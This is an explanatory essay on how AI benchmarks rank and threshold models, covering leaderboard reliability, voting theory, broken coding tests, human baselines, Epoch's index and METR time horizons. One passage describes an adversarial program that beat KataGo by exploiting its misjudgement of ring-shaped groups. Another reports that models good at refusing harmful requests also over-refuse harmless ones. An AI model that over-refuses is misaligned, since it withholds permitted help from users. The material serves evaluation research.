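Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder tests, new questions added regularly, published margins of error, and rules set in advance for retiring a benchmark. They also point out that saturation can be good news if the best models have mastered the skill. A buyer can then ignore the ranking and choose by price.

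### Why more tasks may not settle the order

Adding tasks helps only if the choice of tasks is what makes the ranking uncertain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 benchmarks for agents, where the result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than with another. If a benchmark uses only two scaffolds, a model may lead because those two suit it, and adding tasks with the same scaffolds will not show this.

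They calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/m + E/(nm))

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that lasts across tasks and scaffolds, T is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, S is the variance from models working better with some scaffolds than others, and E is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the differences in scores contain no noise. Suppose M = 1, T = 4, S = 1 and E = 3.

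| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.62 |
| Unlimited tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks, 4 scaffolds | 0.69 |

The first and last designs both need 100 runs per model. In this example, spreading those runs over more scaffolds is better than adding any number of tasks.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that, on nine real benchmarks, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability across the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models, compared with 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold. So a company buying one of the tested systems can generally trust their order on the benchmark's kind of task, but a company putting a model in its own software has much less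 reason to trust the model rankings. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks when ranking models across many kinds of work. They project that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Combining nine sets of results into one ranking then creates a different problem.

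### A weak newcomer can swap the leaders

Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average rank over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on the other two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then model C joins. It is worse than B on every task, but it beats A on the two tasks A lost to B. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B leads, even though neither model's performance has changed.

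| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| 2 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| 4 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| 5 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Average rank | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C comes last. Adding C arguably reveals something real, that A loses to B by enough on tasks 4 and 5 for another model to fit in between. But C is in the ranking only if somebody chooses to enter it, and B's developer could do so to put B first.

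Replacing average rank with a more sophisticated rule does not fully solve this. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) treats each task as a voter who ranks the models, so the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections applies. Arrow proved that with at least three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into a single ranking and also meet three conditions. If every voter prefers A to B, the result must rank A above B. No one voter may decide the whole result. The order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two, a condition that average rank breaks.

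Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this reasoning to AI benchmarks in 2024. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, a benchmark whose tasks rank the models very differently cannot produce a stable overall ranking, because small changes can alter the result. The ranking is more stable when the tasks agree. If A had beaten B on all five tasks, no new model could have put B ahead. Equal practice before testing should therefore also help, because it brings the rankings on different tasks closer together.

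Averaging scores also avoids this problem, because adding C doesn't change A's or B's average. But a task whose scores span 60 points will then count for much more than one whose scores span 5. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Vote'n'Rank* that averaging scores may have created an illusion of progress, and propose voting rules instead. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the rankings.

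### Results that go in a circle

Some sets of results have no best system. Suppose one task ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

The same thing can happen in a single game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but human amateurs could easily beat it, and KataGo beats those amateurs. The program won by exploiting a weakness rather than by playing Go well. Mainly, KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring and does not defend them until it is too late. People can learn the trick too, and one strong amateur used it to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help.

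No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because each of the three players would need a higher rating than the one it beats. As Singh and colleagues note, the rating model that Arena uses assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If three players form a circle in which each beats the next 97 percent of the time, and all pairs play equally often, the model gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for each player in every game.

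KataGo's rating still predicts well how it will do against ordinary opponents, but not how it will do against someone looking for its weaknesses, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered the problem. A table of results for each pair of players would at least have shown the circle once the attacker was included. Repairing the weakness is harder. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including training on examples of the attack and using a different kind of neural network. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

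### Do tests with the same label agree?

A ranking may also be reliable but measure something other than its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or problems with answer formats. If the labels are right, two bias tests should rank models more similarly than a bias test and a reasoning test do.

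Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias, or two meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, often had rank correlations near zero or below, so a model that comes first on one bias test may do badly on another. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours.

Rankings on different reasoning tests agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge tests, possibly because both kinds of test depend on the same general ability. Zhang and colleagues also found that, after equal practice, one factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores across their models and benchmarks. If scores mostly reflect a general ability, first place in "reasoning" is evidence that a model is good overall, but weak evidence that it is especially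 good at reasoning.

How a test was scored sometimes affected its results more than what it was supposed to measure. Free-response tests marked by an AI judge tended to rank models in a similar order, even when the tests covered different subjects. A multiple-choice test of refusal gave results closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-response refusal tests.

BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models, but a high rank on it may mostly reflect good reasoning. In one question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that merely reasons badly. The ranking by BBQ accuracy resembles rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

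Desai and colleagues suggest that anyone who designs a benchmark should say precisely what it is meant to measure and then compare its ranking with those of existing tests. They have published their data so that others can do this easily. The comparison sometimes supports a benchmark's stated purpose. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, matched other tests of over-refusal much better than it matched tests of any ability. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse too many harmless ones, so a developer could improve a model's rank on one of these measures through changes that lower its rank on the other.

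### When the tests are wrong

A benchmark can test the right skill and still grade answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified gave models real bug reports and change requests from open-source software projects, then ran each project's own tests on the models' code. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a more reliable subset of an older benchmark, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark should no longer be used to judge the strongest models.

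*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports OpenAI's reasons. Some tests rejected correct code because it lacked details the task had never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features the task had not requested. The tasks had also been public for so long that models could have seen the solutions in training.

Together, these faults can change how models rank, because only some models can pass a test that depends on an unstated name. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have this fault. Model A solves all 70 sound tasks and fails the other 30. Model B solves only 62 of the sound tasks, but it has memorized enough of the original projects' code to pass 12 of the faulty ones. B ranks first, by 74 to 70, although A did better on the sound tasks.

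OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit found that about 30 percent of its public tasks were broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent were broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the set. Those passes are poor evidence of programming ability, whether they came from memorized solutions or from tests that accepted bad code.

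Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with a record of how people checked the tasks, what they removed and any unstated requirements in the tests, along with a separate score for any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner. OpenAI has not published which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it found broken, so outsiders cannot recalculate the ranking without them.

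## Where does a threshold come from, and what does it hide?

A weak newcomer or a rival's lucky score can't change whether a system meets a fixed standard, so a threshold avoids several faults of rankings. But somebody has to choose the standard, and that choice can determine whether every system passes or almost none does.

Testers usually set a threshold in one of four ways. They ask experts what a barely competent candidate would get right, they measure how well people do, they require the work to meet every criterion on a list, or they require the right answer every time they repeat a question.

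### Picturing a barely competent candidate

Many professional licensing exams use a method that William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service described in 1971. Judges who know the job imagine a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, they estimate the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The probabilities add up to the candidate's expected score, which becomes the pass mark. Suppose three judges do this for a five-question bookkeeping test.

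| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.50 | 2.95 | 2.55 | 3.00 |

On average, the judges expect the borderline candidate to get 3 of the 5 questions right, so the pass mark is 3. But Judge A's estimates add up to 3.5, which a candidate needs four correct answers to reach. Someone with three correct answers passes with this panel but would fail if Judge A had set the mark alone. Real panels are usually larger, and organisers often let the judges revise their estimates after seeing how past candidates did, so the supposedly fixed standard partly depends on how other people performed.

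Judges may also find the estimates hard to make. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a test the teachers knew well, and the predictions for borderline pupils were still inaccurate. Another method avoids these estimates by starting with people instead of questions. Supervisors sort workers into competent and not yet competent, both groups take the test, and the testers put the pass mark where it best separates them.

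Both methods depend on a pattern in human ability that AI systems may not share. A bookkeeper who can answer question 5 can almost certainly answer question 1, so a score of 3 usually means the candidate has the basic skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave people and AI models questions that most people find easy. People did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions (76 and 77 percent correct) and best on questions about images (84 percent). The models did best on the mathematical questions (98 percent) and worst on images (83 percent). People answered a larger set of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The difference in order still suggests that a pass mark which guarantees basic skills in a person may not guarantee them in a model.

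### Is every pass mark arbitrary?

Gene Glass, an education researcher, argued in 1978 that all such pass marks are arbitrary, because skill increases gradually and nothing in it marks the point where incompetence ends. A pass mark averaged from judges' opinions is still a matter of opinion, even if it is calculated to two decimal places. James Popham replied the same year that "arbitrary" can mean capricious, or only that somebody had to use judgement, and that people can't avoid decisions of the second kind.

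A threshold can be useful even if its exact value is arbitrary. People mature at different ages, but a voting age of eighteen is public, applies equally to everyone, and settles who can vote. DARPA's ten-hour limit for its desert race was also arbitrary, but it was useful because the teams knew it in advance and a vehicle that took longer could not win the prize. Publishing a threshold early also stops developers from choosing a standard that suits their scores.

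Popham's reply justifies using a threshold to make a decision, but not treating a pass as proof of competence. Glass's objection matters most for systems close to the threshold, where luck can decide the result. Suppose the threshold is 90 of 100 tasks. A system that would solve 88 percent of such tasks in the long run will pass about one time in three, and one that would solve 92 percent will fail about one time in six.

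### Meeting every criterion

Some benchmarks list what the work must contain and fail it if anything important is missing. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can work like senior software engineers, groups its criteria by seriousness. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the two most serious groups, and missing a less serious criterion never causes a failure. The argument for this strictness is that one overstated claim in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

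Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work and requires an attempt to meet 95 percent of the rubric to pass. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8 percent of attempts. A percentage rule is simpler, but if all items count equally, a tax return could pass with one serious mistake and fail with several trivial ones.

AA-Briefcase shows how much a strict rule can change how well a model appears to perform. Its 91 tasks come from simulated business projects and call for work such as financial models and board presentations, often based on hundreds of emails, messages and data files. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of rubric criteria. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that the model met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50 percent.

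The 3 percent is hard to interpret because the launch results include no human score. Some criteria depend on requirements hidden in the source files, and a human consultant might also miss one or two. A client might still accept the work, in which case the rule is stricter than the client's standard.

A list of criteria can also be too lenient, because it covers only the faults its designers thought of. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page describes a fix in the company's legal benchmark, where judges check the work against the source documents. Work that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

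By December 2026 newer models led AA-Briefcase, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781, compared with 1669 for Claude Fable 5.1, from September. These ratings show that newer models are improving relative to older ones, but because the scale has no zero, they can't show whether the best model still meets every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks.

### Being right every time

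Humanity's First Exam requires models to be right repeatedly. It has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to calculate how often a model would be right on four tries out of four. If c of the six answers are correct, then

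P(four tries all correct) = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 answers from n. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83 percent on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33 percent, on four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

The five best models by this measure were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8 percent of groups. With a pass mark of 90 percent, the number of models that pass depends almost entirely on whether the rule scores single tries or requires all 16 answers to be right.

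| What counts as success | Models at 90 percent or more, of 18 |
|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 16 tries across a group | 18 |
| A correct answer on one try | 12 |
| Four correct answers to the same question | 9 |
| Sixteen correct answers across a group | 1 |

Only GPT-6.2 Astra passes the strictest rule, at 92.4 percent. The ranking hardly changes between the single-try rule and the 16-answer rule, with only two pairs of neighbouring models swapping places, but the gaps grow a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers must be correct.

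Models with the same average can differ in consistency because their mistakes follow different patterns. Suppose models X and Y both average 90 percent on 100 questions. X always answers the same 90 correctly and fails the other 10. Y has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each try. If each model tries every question four times, X gets 90 questions right every time and Y gets about 66. Over 16 tries, X still gets 90, but Y gets about 19.

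X is better by the strict rule, but Y may be easier to fix. A user who asks Y each question five times and takes the most common answer will be right at least 99 percent of the time, at five times the cost. Repeating the question doesn't help with X, so its user has to find out which questions it fails and give them to someone else. On Humanity's First Exam, roughly half of the models' shortfall came from questions they failed every time, and the rest from questions they failed only sometimes.

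It also matters whether the mistakes fall in the same groups, because a single mistake is enough to fail a group. Among the 12 best models, most of the failed groups had a mistake on only one of the four questions. A model that fails the mug question may therefore count the mugs correctly in a slightly different picture, which makes its failures hard to predict.

These results do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on their panel got it wrong while they were writing the test. The choice of 16 repeats is also arbitrary. With enough repeats, any system that ever makes a mistake would fail, and so would a person. A company can avoid an arbitrary threshold by using the number of correct answers in a row that its own process needs.

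### Differences among systems that all fail or all pass

Agents' Last Exam gives AI agents projects that professionals have already completed, such as laying out a circuit board or extracting figures from a company's financial filing. Programs do most of the scoring, and an agent passes a task only if it gets full credit. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reports a statement by the Berkeley researchers who built the benchmark that every frontier agent scored 0 percent on the hardest tasks. But *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that four combinations of model and software each passed one of the 38 hardest tasks, while the rest passed none. The table shows five of the combinations.

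| Agent | Hardest tasks passed, of 38 | Average score, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Droid with GPT-5.5 | 1 | 11.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

The two Codex agents tie on the pass mark, although one earned some credit and the other earned none. Cursor ranks above Codex with GPT-5.5 on it, despite a slightly lower average score. The average score also hides some differences. Many tasks require the work to meet a condition, such as a machine's cutting tool never colliding with anything, and Sun and colleagues give no credit for work that fails it, however good the rest is.

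Agents have since improved on the benchmark as a whole. The best agent in the first tests passed 24 percent of all the public tasks. In July 2026 Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported 30.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average score of 53.6. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a newer version with 122 tasks, has Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 45.9 percent and an average score of 77.4. The leaderboard doesn't list results for the hardest tasks separately, so it can't show whether agents now pass them.

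Two systems with nearly the same pass rate can have very different average scores. In the newer results, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of the 122 tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, running in the same software, passed 36, but their average scores were 48.4 and 58.9. If each pass counts as 100, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 26 on the tasks it failed and MiniMax averaged about 42. MiniMax may be the better choice for a buyer whose staff will repair the failures, if a higher score means less to repair.

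Lenient thresholds hide differences among systems that pass. On Humanity's First Exam, 14 of the 18 models score 100 percent if one correct answer in 16 is enough. Their scores range from 44.7 to 92.4 percent if all 16 must be correct.

When every system fails a task, the task itself may be at fault. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined tasks that no agent had completed in a benchmark of command-line work. It accepted 78 as credible examples of work beyond current agents, but found that the other 47 needed repair, exclusion or more evidence. Even when a task is solvable, agents may spend most of their time installing software and never reach the intended problem, so a zero is poor evidence about the skill the task is meant to test.

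### Which humans count as "human level"?

A threshold based on human performance depends on which people are chosen, though it seems less arbitrary than a number chosen by a panel. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. Artificial Analysis gives the human scores on GPQA as 65 percent for experts with doctorates and 34 percent for skilled non-experts with web access. A model that scored 50 percent would pass a threshold set at the non-experts' score but not one set at the experts' score.

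Researchers choose very different groups of people to set the threshold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, working under the same conditions as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Choosing the best attempt raises the standard, just as publishing the best of several scores improves a developer's reported result.

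The time limit and tools also matter. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a loose limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agent they were compared with. The stronger human attempt beat the agent on most tasks, but this shows only that a person with the model can do better than the model alone.

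*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) took its human times from the five fastest people to solve each problem on a mathematics and programming website. A model slower than those five might still be faster than nearly everyone else. Some of the five may also have used AI, especially on the later problems.

Weak baselines can make AI look better than it is. Suppose half of all experts can solve a task and a benchmark tests only two of them. There is a one-in-four chance that both will fail, and a model that then solves the task will appear to have beaten the experts. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons with AI. Missing details can also prevent later researchers from using a baseline properly. Romero and colleagues wanted to compare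 models with particular groups of people, but one dataset of answers from 189 British and American residents had no information about individuals, so they could not divide it by group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why.

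Those differences can reverse the conclusion on Humanity's First Exam. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. The best models look better than that on a single try, at 96 to 98 percent, but worse when the measure is getting all 16 answers to a question right, at 85.8 percent. The second comparison is unfair because nobody asked people to answer repeatedly. Four people each answered every original question once, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136.

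The human figure is also higher because Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3 percent. They had only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the researchers attributed nearly all their wrong answers to human error. In one case, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one.

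A claim of human-level performance applies only to what the test measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the model as effectively level with people on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, because it beat a human baseline for action efficiency on 96 percent of the levels. This is good evidence that the model can solve such puzzles in few moves, but it still made at least one mistake in about a sixth of the groups on Humanity's First Exam.

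"Human level" is also a comparison, but with people instead of rival systems, so it can mislead in some of the same ways as a ranking. A model that scored 40 percent on GPQA would beat the skilled non-experts and still get most of the questions wrong. Some jobs need much more than human accuracy. A calculator that made as many mistakes as a careful accountant would not be good enough, for example. The comparison group can also change. If professionals start to do better work with AI tools, a model that once matched them may fall behind without getting any worse. The Remote Labor Index avoids this last problem by comparing AI with finished pieces of professional work, which stay the same even if professionals improve.

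## Can one scale show both the order and the level?

No existing scale fully shows both the order and the level. The Epoch Capabilities Index orders models and predicts their benchmark scores, but it doesn't show which jobs they can do. Two other scales have levels that are easier to interpret. ADeLe rates the demands of each test question, and the time horizon measures tasks by how long people take to do them. Both have been tried on a limited range of tasks, and the time horizon did not fit the results on freelance work.

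### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks become saturated within a few years, so no single one can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its index. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

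Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This S-shaped curve also converts Elo ratings into expected results, but here the benchmark's difficulty replaces the opponent's rating. A model whose ability equals that difficulty should score 50 percent.

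Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. The table shows the formula applied to two models.

| Model | Ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
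| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |

GPT-5's ability is 4.6 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.966, so the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72 percent. GPT-5 leads on both benchmarks, but by 36 percentage points on one and 68 on the other. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well near its difficulty, but models far above it all get nearly the same score, as do models far below it.

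Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so Epoch estimates them together from the scores, using models that have taken several benchmarks to connect those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose every slope is 0.1. Model P takes only benchmark X and scores 50 percent, so its ability equals X's difficulty. Model Q scores 88 percent on X, which puts it 20 points above P. Q also scores 50 percent on benchmark Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model R takes only Y and scores 88 percent, which puts it 20 points above Q. R must then be 40 points above P, although they never took the same test, and should score about 98 percent on X.

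Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### What fixes the zero and the unit

As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Somebody therefore has to choose where zero is and how large a point should be, because the scores cannot determine either.

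Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-5 had an ability of about 2.6. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so a model that scores 160 does not have twice the ability of one that scores 80.

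Epoch changed how it estimates scores in November 2026. It had previously found the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores, and had measured uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) described the new method, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. They wanted better-justified margins of error and a direct way to compare two models. The published score is now the average of the plausible values, with a range that has a 90 percent probability of containing the true score. The two reference models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed.

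The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that scores near 0 or 100 percent are less noisy than those in the middle. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50 percent, it is 2.8 points for one expected to score 98 percent.

Epoch treats a score of 100 percent as 99.9 percent because the noise formula cannot handle a perfect score. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the index. Under the formula, a perfect ARC-AGI score treated as 99.9 percent would, taken alone, imply an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while the same score treated as 99 percent would imply only 22 points. A model's other scores would reduce that difference, but Epoch still had to choose which value to use.

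### What does a score of 174 mean?

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index. By the formula, a model with that ability should score about 91 percent on WeirdML and nearly 100 percent on ARC-AGI. So the index does show a level, but only of benchmark performance. Epoch AI calls absolute scores "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models.

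To tell from a score which jobs a model can do, researchers would also have to test models on those jobs and link the results to the index. When Epoch tried models on its employees' work, even those with the highest index scores fell short of the standard for staff.

A single number also does not show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An employer choosing between the two families would need to know whether the job involved code or images.

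Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering to show where a model is stronger or weaker than its overall score suggests. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 160, but its other results are weaker. Epoch scales the separate scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

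The index also shares one weakness with rankings. Epoch recalculates everything when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed.

### Rating the questions instead

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), introduced by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in 2025, avoids this problem by rating the questions first. Its 18 scales cover several fields of knowledge and abilities such as logical reasoning. An AI model compares each question with written descriptions of the levels and rates how much it demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. On most knowledge scales, for example, level 3 means what people learn in high school and level 5 means graduate study. The rater isn't given any model's answers, so adding a new model cannot change the ratings.

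A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Researchers can then predict how it will do on a new question by rating what the question demands on each scale. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in logical reasoning and 2 in chemistry. It will probably answer a question that demands level 4 reasoning and level 1 chemistry, and fail one that demands level 2 reasoning and level 4 chemistry. Researchers could not predict that difference from the model's score on the Epoch index if both questions came from the same benchmark.

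The abilities are only approximate, because the calculation assigns each question to the scale on which it is most demanding. If a question requires level 4 reasoning and level 3 chemistry, a model that fails only because it knows no chemistry will lose credit for reasoning. The first version of the question set also has no questions rated above 5, so the scores of the strongest models are extrapolations. The questions are all text, so nobody can use these results to predict whether a model will produce an acceptable floor plan.

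Level 3 may also be much rarer among people on one scale than on another. Romero and colleagues try to correct this by tying every scale to the world's population:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people in the world who would answer the question correctly. The base B is the factor by which that share falls with each level, and Romero and colleagues estimate it separately for each scale. At level 3, one person in 1,000 can answer the question if B is 10, and one in 64 can if B is 4. Once researchers know B for two scales, they can convert levels on both into shares of humanity and compare levels across the two scales. Romero and colleagues liken this to James Watt's horsepower, which used a familiar reference to put the power of very different machines on one scale.

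Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues asked a language model to estimate what share of the world's people would answer each one correctly. They used results from international school tests and several tests of adults. For each question, they described the people who took the test and told the model how many answered correctly. The model had to allow for differences such as age and schooling, and for what people forget after leaving school.

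Romero and colleagues checked the method by having the language model predict a whole sample's results from those of one group within it. With the best instructions, the model made small errors and mostly kept the questions in order of difficulty. This is good evidence that the method can extend results from some test-takers to others, but weaker evidence that it can extend them to people who never take such tests. They also found that, compared with people, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in its other abilities.

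The resulting scale combines criterion-referenced written descriptions with norm-referenced shares of humanity. Neither measures how often a model would finish a client's project.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that needs less explanation. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then tests how often a model succeeds. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it should complete half the time, not how long the model can work. In March 2025 METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

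METR fits another S-shaped curve. If h is the model's 50 percent horizon and t is the time a person needs, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h/t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The table shows two invented models.

| | Model X, β = 0.6 | Model Y, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
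| 98 percent horizon | 40 seconds | 5 minutes |

X ranks first at a 50 percent success rate, but Y ranks first at 80 and 98 percent. A company that can check the work cheaply and retry might prefer X, while one that needs the work to be right the first time should prefer Y. A "one-hour horizon" is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

METR cautions that its tasks, mostly software problems that a program can score, are tidier than most real work. The choice of curve also matters. Alexander Barry, a statistician who worked with METR on this question and now runs Epoch's index, wrote in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026) that the statistical model increasingly affects the results.

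One likely reason is that models have begun to succeed at most of the longest tasks, so their horizons are longer than any task in the data. Suppose the longest tasks take people 8 hours and a model completes 80 percent of them. Its 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours if β is 0.6, but about 18 hours if β is 1.2. Finding out which is right would require longer tasks, which are expensive to build and to have people complete.

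Converting Epoch index scores into hours could give them the meaning they lack. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ability into a time horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested. Among the remaining models, ability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. If that were still true, Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a horizon about 28 times as long.

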